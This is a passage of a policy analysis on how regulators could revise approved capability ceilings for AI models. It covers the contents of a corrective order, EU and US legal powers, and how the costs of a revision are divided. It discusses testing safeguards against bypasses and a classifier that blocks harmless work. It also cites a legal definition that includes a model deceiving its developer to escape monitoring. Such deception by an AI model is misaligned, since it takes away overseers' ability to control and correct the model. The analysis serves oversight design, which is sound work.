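Six days after the order, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for much of the information it lacked. They asked what the order's factual basis was, whether Anthropic had a chance to correct the problem, who would decide on restoring access, and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An AI regulator should answer these questions in the order itself.

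### What an order should contain

For the invented model, an order could read as follows:

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | These weights succeeded in 144 of 400 new runs with a public scaffold, above the ceiling of 30%. |
| Scope | The order covers these weights on the holder's servers and on every company that hosts them. |
| Required action | Within 24 hours, the holder must cap unverified users at 800,000 tokens per attempt. Within 30 days, it must install a safeguard against the hazardous tasks. |
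| Alternatives | The holder may propose another measure that protects the public at least as well. |
| Exceptions | Staff and independent testers may use the full model to repair and retest it. |
| Expiry | The cap lasts 30 days. If the safeguard is not ready by then, only verified users may use the model. |
| Appeal | An independent panel will decide any appeal within 10 working days. |
| Conditions for lifting | The regulator will lift the cap once the safeguard passes the tests listed in the order. |

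In its finding, the regulator should separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects. This helps the holder find the cause and lets outsiders judge whether the order is too strict or too weak. To define the order's scope, the regulator should identify the weights by their hash and set a restriction the holder can enforce. If the holder cannot apply the restriction selectively, as Anthropic could not apply one by nationality, the regulator should treat the order as a full suspension when it weighs the harm.

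Alternatives matter because the holder usually knows its own systems better than the regulator. For example, the holder might be able to verify users within a day, which would make the token cap unnecessary. Aviation's rule on alternative methods of compliance is a good model because the regulator must approve the change first.

An order with an expiry date should state what happens when that date passes. If the regulator has confirmed the breach, a missed deadline should lead to a stricter order. Such a rule might have led regulators to ground the 737 MAX when Boeing did not finish its software on time. If the regulator is acting on an unconfirmed report, the order should lapse unless the regulator produces better evidence. This would have put pressure on the Commerce Department to explain what it had found.

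A developer could exploit the order's time limit by delaying the regulator's tests until the order expired. The time limit should therefore pause whenever the developer withholds access to the weights or records that the testers need.

An appeal also has to be quick enough to matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a court on 23 June to cancel the Fable 5 order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. An emergency restriction should normally stay in force during an appeal, but the panel should be able to replace it with a milder one while considering the evidence.

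### When the regulator should lift the order

The conditions for lifting an order depend on what went wrong. If a retest shows that the original finding came from a scoring error, the regulator should lift the order and restore the approval unchanged. If the holder retrains the model to remove the capability, the new weights need their own approval. The regulator should test them with the scaffold that exposed the breach and with other methods, because the training may only have made the capability harder to elicit.

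A safeguard can make the model safe enough to use again, but the old ceiling of 30% is still wrong, because the invented model would still score 36% with safeguards off. The regulator can lift the emergency restrictions, but it also has to replace the ceiling. The upper confidence bound from the 400 runs was 40.7%, and multiplying it by the original allowance of 1.6 gives about 65%. That allowance was too small last time, so the regulator has little reason to reduce it now. If a ceiling of 65% belongs in a higher approval class, the holder should have to meet the duties of that class before the temporary controls end.

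The order should state how well the new safeguard has to perform. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% confident that a known bypass works less than 1% of the time. If testers make $n$ independent attempts and the safeguard blocks them all, they need

$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 299$. If even one attempt gets through, they need a larger test. Repeating the same prompt 299 times would prove much less, so the attempts should vary the wording and the task.

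Passing this test is almost no evidence about bypasses that nobody has tried, so the regulator should also give independent testers a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to look for others. A reasonable condition is that they find no reliable way to make the protected model exceed the original 30% on the hazardous tasks. The regulator should not require that they find no bypasses, because Anthropic expects any current model to have some.

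The regulator should also limit how much harmless work the safeguard may block, because a classifier that rejects every request would pass the security tests. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic admitted that harmless requests would be affected but did not publish how many. Testers could run a fixed set of ordinary coding tasks before and after the change, and the regulator could refuse a correction that blocks more than an agreed share of them.

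The regulator could restore access in stages, first to verified users and then to a small share of the public, while the holder watches for attempts to repeat the bypass. The move from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 in June was similar, although the government did not announce the conditions for each stage in advance.

Finally, when a regulator lifts an order, it should state the conditions for restoring it. Lawyers at Spencer Fane, which represented Legion LegalTech, point out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick's letter of 30 June neither defines criteria for restoring the controls nor guarantees notice, a hearing or an appeal. For the invented model, the regulator could restore the token cap within a day if an independent laboratory repeatedly gets the protected version above 30%. It would need to make a new finding before restricting the model for any other reason.

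## Who can order a revision under present and proposed law

No regulator certifies capability ceilings yet, so no law deals directly with correcting one. The closest equivalent is the power to restrict a model because of something learned since its release. The European Commission has had that power over the most capable general-purpose models since August 2026. California, Illinois and New York appear to have no such power, and the US government had to use export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June. Several American proposals would create one, but the two that state a threshold would require evidence that a catastrophe is close.

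The invented example is a useful test of each regime. In it, a public scaffold took the approved model to 36%, above its ceiling of 30%, although the holder had changed nothing and broken no condition.

### The European Union

The EU doesn't approve general-purpose models before release, so the Commission would be judging the model for the first time instead of reopening an approval. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers under the AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model (Article 92), and the Commission can require changes (Article 93). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

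Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can prompt an evaluation. The Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. A university team with a better scaffold has no right under Article 90 to start an evaluation, but it could take its results to the panel.

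The European Commission can get the access it would need to repeat such a result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. These rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

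The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It doesn't require a breach of the rules or an imminent disaster. Better elicitation could therefore be enough to justify a request, but only if the evaluation connects the 36% score to large-scale harm.

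The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. The article requires no separate finding for these stronger measures, only that they be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would presumably need at least the same serious concern, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

Neither article sets a deadline for finishing an evaluation. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation provides a faster route in urgent cases, allowing the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine.

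But the fast route requires both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. The holder in the example has broken no rules. The Commission might be able to show an infringement if the holder ignored a credible report of the new scaffold, since the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to update their risk assessments. If the holder behaved properly, the Commission would probably have to use the slower route, even though the danger would be the same.

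The implementing regulation's rule on reopening applies to fine proceedings that the Commission has closed. The Commission can reopen them if, for example, it relied on incomplete or incorrect information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. It isn't obvious that a new scaffold meets either condition, because the original score accurately reported the result of a weak test and the model hasn't changed. The Commission could argue that publishing the scaffold changed the risk by giving more people access to the capability. It could also start a new evaluation, which doesn't require reopening the proceedings.

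A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they are based on. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, had called for stronger rights of defence when the Commission consulted on a draft. A company can also challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts, though the decision normally stays in force during the case.

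Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit overseeing the most capable models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. He cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Independence rules could reduce the supply of evaluators further. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people best at elicitation have worked for the developers.

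### California's law on independent verifiers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a scheme for recognising expert AI auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for choosing these auditors and procedures for suspending them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one.

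Suppose a verifier concludes in 2028 that a model can't exceed 30% on the hazardous tasks, and a year later the model exceeds 30% with a new scaffold. SB 813 has no procedure for correcting the conclusion. The verifier doesn't have to withdraw its report, and the developer doesn't have to order a new audit or restrict the model. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

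The agency could act only against the verifier. It must consider grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. A verifier that tested carefully with the methods available in 2028 would give the agency none of these grounds. If the model later caused harm and the victim sued, the audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the victim could use the later finding to challenge the audit.

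An earlier version of the bill would have come much closer to letting certifiers revoke a certificate. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 text had private organisations certify AI models and decertify any that did not meet their requirements. Depending on those requirements, a new test result could have been enough to decertify a model. The legislature had dropped this scheme by June 2026, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill still raised the question of whether a verifier could determine that a model needed "periodic reassessment". The final text omits that question too.

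SB 53, California's other main law on advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties for noncompliance. It doesn't give anyone the power to order a revision of a certified ceiling.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois and New York also rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on a model before they deploy it or a substantially modified version, and have an independent audit every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty starts in 2028, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort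 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The new scaffold would probably not trigger another report in Illinois, because the developer has not modified the model. An annual audit might reveal the 36% score, but the state appears to have no power to restrict the model because of it.

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. This deadline is harder to delay than the one in the aviation rule, which runs from the manufacturer's own conclusion. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days.

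A high test score is unlikely to count as an incident, though. New York's definition, in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, includes catastrophic harm that has happened, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. These are all events, whereas the finding in the example is new knowledge about a model that has not yet done any damage.

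New York's RAISE Act goes beyond requiring reports by creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. The office might be able to require developers to report new evidence about a released model's capability. A rule allowing the office to withdraw the model would be much harder to defend, because its rules must implement the Act, whose main duties concern disclosure. The Act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

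### California's proposal for halt orders

In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended going much further, by giving California the power to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models. Varona (2026) describes the recommendations as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight. They would need new legislation. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on a report by Anadolu Agency, confirms that the state has no such power now.

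State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction, but the model would stay offline unless the court intervened. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its guidance.

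This would correct some of the faults of the June order against Fable 5, such as its open-ended term, but would not help much in the invented example. The state would probably learn of the 36% score, because licensed verifiers would test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. But officials could order a halt only if the score was evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control.

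The rule for ending an order also suits a temporary emergency better than an incorrect capability ceiling. A newly discovered capability stays in the weights, so the danger would end only if the developer added a safeguard or limited access, or if potential targets improved their defences.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has given members of Congress a private draft bill that would grant a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt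 the model.

Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk" to the department. An evaluator who found only that an earlier capability estimate was too low would not have to file this report. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could weaken rules that might reveal such a finding.

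The draft bill would give a regulator less power over releases than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in June. In an essay that the California Assembly committee quotes, he used the FAA as his example and wrote that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if a model doesn't meet high safety standards. Under his proposal, a regulator could reverse a release because the model failed a test. Under the draft, it would also have to persuade a judge that very serious harm was foreseeable in the near term. Amodei's essay also proposed testing for automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. The draft's power to block a model covers three sources of risk, and automated AI research is not one of them.

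### OpenAI's request and the Jayapal framework

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The pre-deployment evaluations would test alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model could pass them and still have more hacking ability than anyone had measured.

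OpenAI also wants developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. This requirement could apply after release, but it wouldn't cover a user getting a higher score with a better scaffold, because that doesn't bypass any controls. As Stanciuc describes it, the request doesn't specify who could reverse a deployment decision or what finding would justify doing so.

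Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a system closer to true approval. Her National AI Charter Act was still an outline in late November and had not been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would need a federal charter to operate, and Congress would approve those worth $1 billion or more. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval.

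Government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing a system in use, so someone would be looking for results like the one in the example. Companies would also have to build in an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. This could be the fastest power in any of these proposals, but the published description doesn't include a finding that inspectors must make first, an appeal process, or conditions for restarting the system. Companies would need a new charter every ten years, which is far too long an interval for retesting a model.

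### Predicting a catastrophe or disproving the approval

A legislature has to decide whether a regulator must predict serious harm before it acts or need only show that the approval rested on a mistake. The table applies the hypothetical finding of 36% to each regime.

| Regime | Finding needed to restrict a model | Would 36% against a ceiling of 30% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Serious, substantiated concern about large-scale harm | Possibly, if the evaluation connects the score to such harm |
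| EU, interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | No, unless the developer also broke a duty |
| California, Illinois and New York statutes | No power to restrict found | No |
| California's halt-order proposal | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable, near-term risk above the stated harm threshold | Probably not |
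| OpenAI's request | None stated for a model already released | Unclear |
| Jayapal's framework | None stated | Possibly |

None of these regimes clearly adopts the lower threshold, under which disproving the approval would be enough to order a revision. The closest examples are the abandoned 2025 version of SB 813 and, outside AI, the NRC's power to correct material errors in a certified reactor design.

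The higher threshold protects users from losing a useful model because of a test result that may mean little in practice. Test scores keep rising, so a rule that treated every result above the ceiling as grounds for a shutdown could take many products offline without preventing much harm. A court hearing also gives some protection against a government that acts on weak evidence or uses a safety order to settle another dispute. That risk is a serious concern because the Commerce Department gave only a limited public explanation of the Fable 5 order.

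But a regulator may be unable to make the forecast. On the earlier assumptions of four attempts a year and one $50 billion disaster per thousand successes, the annual chance of a disaster at a success rate of 36% is

$$4 \times 0.36 \times 0.001 \approx 0.14\%,$$

or about 1 in 700. The damage would be fifty times the $1 billion in Anthropic's draft, but a judge could reasonably doubt that a 1-in-700 chance is a foreseeable, near-term risk. If only one success in ten thousand led to disaster, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000, and testing the model can't settle which figure is right.

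Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading AI laboratories have disclosed caused no widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. This is some evidence that such disasters are rare, but it gives a court almost no basis for estimating how rare. The second 737 MAX crash shows the danger of relying on a low estimate, since it had looked unlikely over so short a period.

The lower threshold depends on something a regulator can measure, since four hundred runs can show that the ceiling was wrong, whatever anyone believes about attackers. It also shortens the period when everyone knows the approval is mistaken but nobody has the power to change it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements, but a certified ceiling can fail even when the system stays the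 same.

A developer could fairly object that it might lose its product without having done anything wrong. It would also have a reason to discourage outside testing, since it could lose its approval over each new scaffold. A regulator might set ceilings so high that they meant little, to avoid constant revisions.

These objections are strong against an automatic shutdown but weak against a retest or a temporary token cap. It would make more sense to require stronger evidence for more severe orders. Proof that the ceiling was wrong should be enough for the regulator to reopen the approval, set a new ceiling and impose mild restrictions in the meantime. To suspend the model, the regulator should also need evidence of serious danger, and a court should review the suspension quickly. The regulator should not have to show that the danger is imminent if waiting would remove the only chance to act,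 as when a developer is about to publish the weights.

California's proposal provides for the least restrictive measure only after officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. A token cap or an identity check is most useful earlier, while there is still time to find out whether anything stronger is necessary.

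## Who bears the cost of a revision

The business that a regulator orders to correct a model may not end up paying for the correction. A holder might spend a few million dollars on a new safeguard, while its customers lose several times as much because the safeguard blocks some of their work. The way the law divides these costs also affects how hard developers test before approval and whether outsiders report what they find later.

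### What a revision costs

Retesting is usually the cheapest part of a revision. The 400 new runs in the invented example cost about $4,000 in computing, though the staff who run and check them cost more. A safeguard takes much more work than retesting. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

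Customers lose service during a suspension, and afterwards they may have harmless requests refused. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A holder has good reason to widen its own margin after a corrective order, because the regulator will notice a dangerous request that gets through, while blocking a harmless one mostly hurts the user.

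A deployer that has promised its customers a working product may owe them money when the model goes offline, and may try to recover that money from the holder. Apart from legal fees, these contract claims move a loss from one business to another, so a regulator that added them to the value of the lost service would count the same loss twice.

Delaying the correction also has a cost. On the higher of the earlier estimates, the correction prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so each month of delay adds about $4.2 million of expected harm, compared with about $420,000 on the lower estimate. Most of this harm would fall on people who have no contract with the holder or its customers, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down.

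### How aviation and nuclear power divide the bill

In aviation, the FAA holds owners and operators responsible for complying with a directive, but that doesn't settle who pays. The FAA estimated that its November 2018 directive on the 737 MAX would cost only $85 an aircraft. In other directives, the FAA often notes that a manufacturer's warranty may cover some of the cost, but that the agency doesn't control warranties. An airline whose warranty has run out may therefore pay to fix a fault in the original design.

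Grounding the MAX cost far more than any work on the aircraft, and Boeing bore part of the airlines' loss. By early 2020 it expected to compensate customers with about $8.3 billion for the grounding and late deliveries, partly in forms other than cash. In January 2021 it settled a US criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, agreeing to terms that included $1.77 billion for airlines. The two figures overlap because Boeing had already allowed for the $1.77 billion in its accounts.

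The Boeing case is weak support for making every holder pay for every correction. Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, while the holder in the invented example broke no condition. The airlines could also bargain because each was a large customer that might order more aircraft, whereas someone with a monthly AI subscription has much less influence.

A US nuclear plant's owner generally pays for a backfit and loses the income from any outage. The owner may be able to recover the money through electricity prices if a state regulator sets them and agrees. The backfit rule in the eCFR provides no compensation, so the owner relies on the cost test done before a backfit is required, when that test applies. The NRC must also consider relevant information about the burden on its own staff and budget.

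The rule refers to the costs of implementing a change "for that facility". A regulator that copied this wording for AI might count the holder's engineering costs and lost sales but leave out its customers' lost work. When a reactor shuts down, its customers can normally get the same electricity from another plant, but a customer deploying an AI model may have no equally good model to switch to. An AI version of the rule should explicitly count customers' losses.

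### Who lost what in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives some evidence about who bears these losses when no rule divides them in advance. Customers kept access to Anthropic's other models, so many lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over an older model. *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project* (Cheong and Applegate) describes Sean McDonnell, a business owner who lost the model partway through a job but had a backup plan.

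Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* reports that Anthropic offered customers who had upgraded after 9 June a refund for the unused part of their plan if they cancelled before 20 June. Customers who still needed the older models had to give up their plan to get the refund. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* reports that some US customers said they had cancelled in time but received nothing. Customers in the European Union had more success, which the outlet attributes to their legal right to withdraw from a digital service within 14 days. These are early accounts from online forums, and Anthropic may have paid more people later.

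A refund also returns only the price. It doesn't pay for a missed deadline or a week spent moving to another model.

Subscribers eventually got back most of the time they had lost with Fable 5, though on worse terms. VTC News gives 23 June, two weeks after the launch, as the original end of their access, but the shutdown came after a little over three days. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for one week, for up to half a subscriber's weekly usage limit. After complaints, it extended this period to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

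Some customers also said the model had become less useful. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the benchmark group BridgeMind reran its coding tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the new classifier for sending too many tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Without Opus 4.8's own result on the same tests, it is hard to tell whether false refusals explain a drop that large.

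Anthropic's loss is harder to measure. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its share sale prospectus that similar orders could seriously damage its reputation, but gives no figure for revenue lost in June.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, because the company's fastest-growing product ran on models the suspension order didn't cover. The low end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. This is one outside forecast, but it suggests that a large developer can absorb a suspension of under three weeks, whereas a developer with only one model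 would have lost all its sales.

### Four ways to divide $30 million

In the invented example, the correction costs $30 million a year, of which $6 million is for engineering and retesting and $24 million is the value of the use that customers lose. The table shows the bill for one year under four rules, assuming that developers pay into the industry fund in proportion to their revenue and that the holder has 10% of the industry's revenue.

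| Rule | Holder pays | Customers pay | Others pay | Holder's average saving from better testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss | $6M | $24M | Nothing | $0.6M |
| The holder pays all | $30M | Nothing | Nothing | $3M |
| Whoever introduced the scaffold or fine-tuning pays | Nothing | Nothing | $30M (the finder) | Nothing |
| An industry fund pays | $3M | Nothing | $27M (other developers) | $0.3M |

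The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the holder could have spent an extra $1 million on elicitation before approval, cutting the chance of a later revision by 10 percentage points. The extra testing would save all parties combined an average of $3 million, but the holder would save more than it spent only if it had to pay the full cost of a revision.

The $3 million figure is probably too high, because the holder would have needed a similar safeguard before launch and that safeguard would have blocked some of the same work. If early discovery avoided only half the cost, the testing would still save $1.5 million on average, so it would be worth doing.

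If the certificate holder and its customers each bear their own losses from a revision, the rule costs little to administer because nobody has to prove what a customer lost. It also gives customers a reason to keep a backup. But it gives the holder too little reason to test. Customers can supply some of that pressure by demanding a refund clause, paying less for a model with a poor record, or leaving after a suspension. This works better for large deployers than for small ones, who can't easily judge how well a developer has tested.

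A holder that pays for everything has a strong reason to test thoroughly before approval and an equally strong reason to keep outsiders from testing later. If an independent laboratory had a 20% chance of finding a breach, giving it access would cost the holder $6 million on average, compared with $1.2 million if each party bore its own loss. The holder could refuse to provide the weights, charge full price for tokens or insist on approving the laboratory's report. If these tactics delayed the finding by a year, the holder would save $30 million and the public would bear $50 million of expected harm on the higher estimate.

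A holder might also overstate its model's capability to get a higher ceiling, so that later testing would be less likely to find capability above it. This would be harmless if the higher ceiling brought stricter duties, but otherwise it would defeat the purpose of the ceiling.

**If whoever introduced the method has to pay**, the rule fails almost completely. The university team in the example spent about $2,000 on 200 runs, and reporting the result could leave it with a bill of $30 million a year. The team would keep quiet, or publish anonymously without warning the holder. A criminal who found the same scaffold wouldn't report it under any rule. It would also be hard to decide who introduced a scaffold that dozens of volunteers had built from one another's code.

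There is a narrower case for charging a deployer that makes the model more dangerous for its own profit. If it adds a forbidden tool or sells a fine-tuned version without permission, it has broken the terms of an approval and should pay for the resulting revision. The regulator should not apply the same rule to someone who tests the model and reports the score.

**When an industry fund pays**, customers get compensation even if the holder goes bankrupt, and no finder faces a ruinous bill. But $1 million of testing saves the holder only $300,000 on average, because its competitors pay for most of its mistakes. Requiring higher contributions from developers with worse records would strengthen the incentive to test. The fund would also give every developer a reason to dislike outside testing, since a breach in any model would cost them all money.

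US nuclear law already has a shared scheme of this kind for serious accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners contribute jointly once the affected plant's insurance runs out. The scheme compensates people harmed by an accident but doesn't pay for backfits, so it is a better model for compensating victims of an AI attack than for compensating deployers who lose a feature.

### Protecting careful holders

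A combination of these rules would probably work better than any one of them. The holder could pay for engineering and retesting and refund customers for service it didn't provide, while customers bore their other losses. If refunds covered $8 million of the customers' $24 million in losses, the holder would pay $14 million and customers $16 million. The extra testing would then save the holder $1.4 million on average, more than its $1 million cost. If refunds came to less than $4 million, the holder would again have too little reason to test.

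The lower bill should apply only to a holder that met the elicitation standard in its approval. A holder that skipped a required method, hid an internal result or missed a retest would pay the whole $30 million. The extra $16 million would give holders a strong reason to follow the standard, and the regulator could usually check from test records whether they had.

A developer with this kind of protection may stop testing once it has done everything on the list, even if its own engineers know of a better scaffold, because further results can only count against it. The approval should therefore require the developer to test the model with any method it already uses in its own products or research, and to report the result. It should also protect the developer only from having to pay, because a model that exceeds its ceiling is equally dangerous whether or not its developer was careful.

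Even under this combination, a holder that admits the laboratory would lose $2.8 million on average when the laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a breach. The regulator can't rely on goodwill for access, so it should make access a condition of the approval.

### Paying people to report

A reward can give outsiders a reason to look for breaches, but it has to cover their failed tests as well as the successful one. If one scaffold in twenty exposes a breach and each costs $2,000 to try, a team spends an average of $40,000 on computing per breach, excluding salaries. A reward of $100,000 might therefore attract serious testers while adding very little to a $30 million bill.

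The industry fund should pay the reward, because a holder that controlled the money could refuse awkward claims or make silence a condition of payment. The fund should pay only after an independent laboratory has reproduced the score, so that testers aren't rewarded for a lucky run. It should also pay at least as much for a finding made before approval as for one made after. Otherwise a tester who had found a better scaffold could earn more by waiting until the regulator had set the ceiling too low.

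When Anthropic announced its reporting programme for Fable 5 bypasses, it didn't mention a reward.

Some finders already have a commercial reason to report faults. Fortune (2026) describes two readings of Amazon's decision to report the Fable 5 bypass to the government: Amazon's researchers may have been alarmed, but the company also sells competing models. If the holder had to pay for every correction, rivals would have even more to gain from finding faults in its model. A regulator should still consider rivals' reports, which can be correct and may be better than anyone else's, but it should make finders declare their interests.

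### Insurance and small businesses

Insurance could turn an unpredictable bill into a regular cost. Suppose an insurer covers 20 holders, each with a 10% chance of a $30 million bill each year. The insurer expects to pay $60 million a year, so each holder would owe at least $3 million in annual premiums. The insurer could charge careful testers less and make every holder pay the first few million dollars of a claim, so that careful testing still saved holders money.

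One new scaffold might push all 20 models above their ceilings at once. The insurer would then owe $600 million, or ten years of expected claims. It would also have almost no past claims to base its prices on. Insurers would probably cap payouts or exclude losses from government orders, at least at first, and the industry fund could cover part of the rest.

A small developer may need insurance more than a large one. If a company with $20 million in revenue owed $30 million, it would probably go bankrupt and its customers would recover little. The regulator could require insurance in proportion to how widely people use the model. It could also limit how much compensation a small developer owes, but it should not relax the corrective order, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

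Losses among small deployers can be very uneven. The $24 million averages $2,400 across 10,000 customers, but most might lose almost nothing, while a company whose only product depends on the blocked function could lose its whole business. The fund could pay part of a small deployer's loss above a set share of its revenue. It should leave some of the loss with the deployer, which would otherwise have less reason to prepare a backup as McDonnell did.

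The holder can also reduce these losses cheaply. It could let deployers leave long contracts without a penalty, and share its retest results so that thousands of small businesses don't each have to repeat the tests. When a safeguard sends a request to an older model, the holder should charge the older model's price. According to FutureSearch, Fable 5's output cost $50 per million tokens at launch, twice the price of Opus output. Customers charged the Fable 5 price for Opus answers would be paying extra for a capability they could no longer use.
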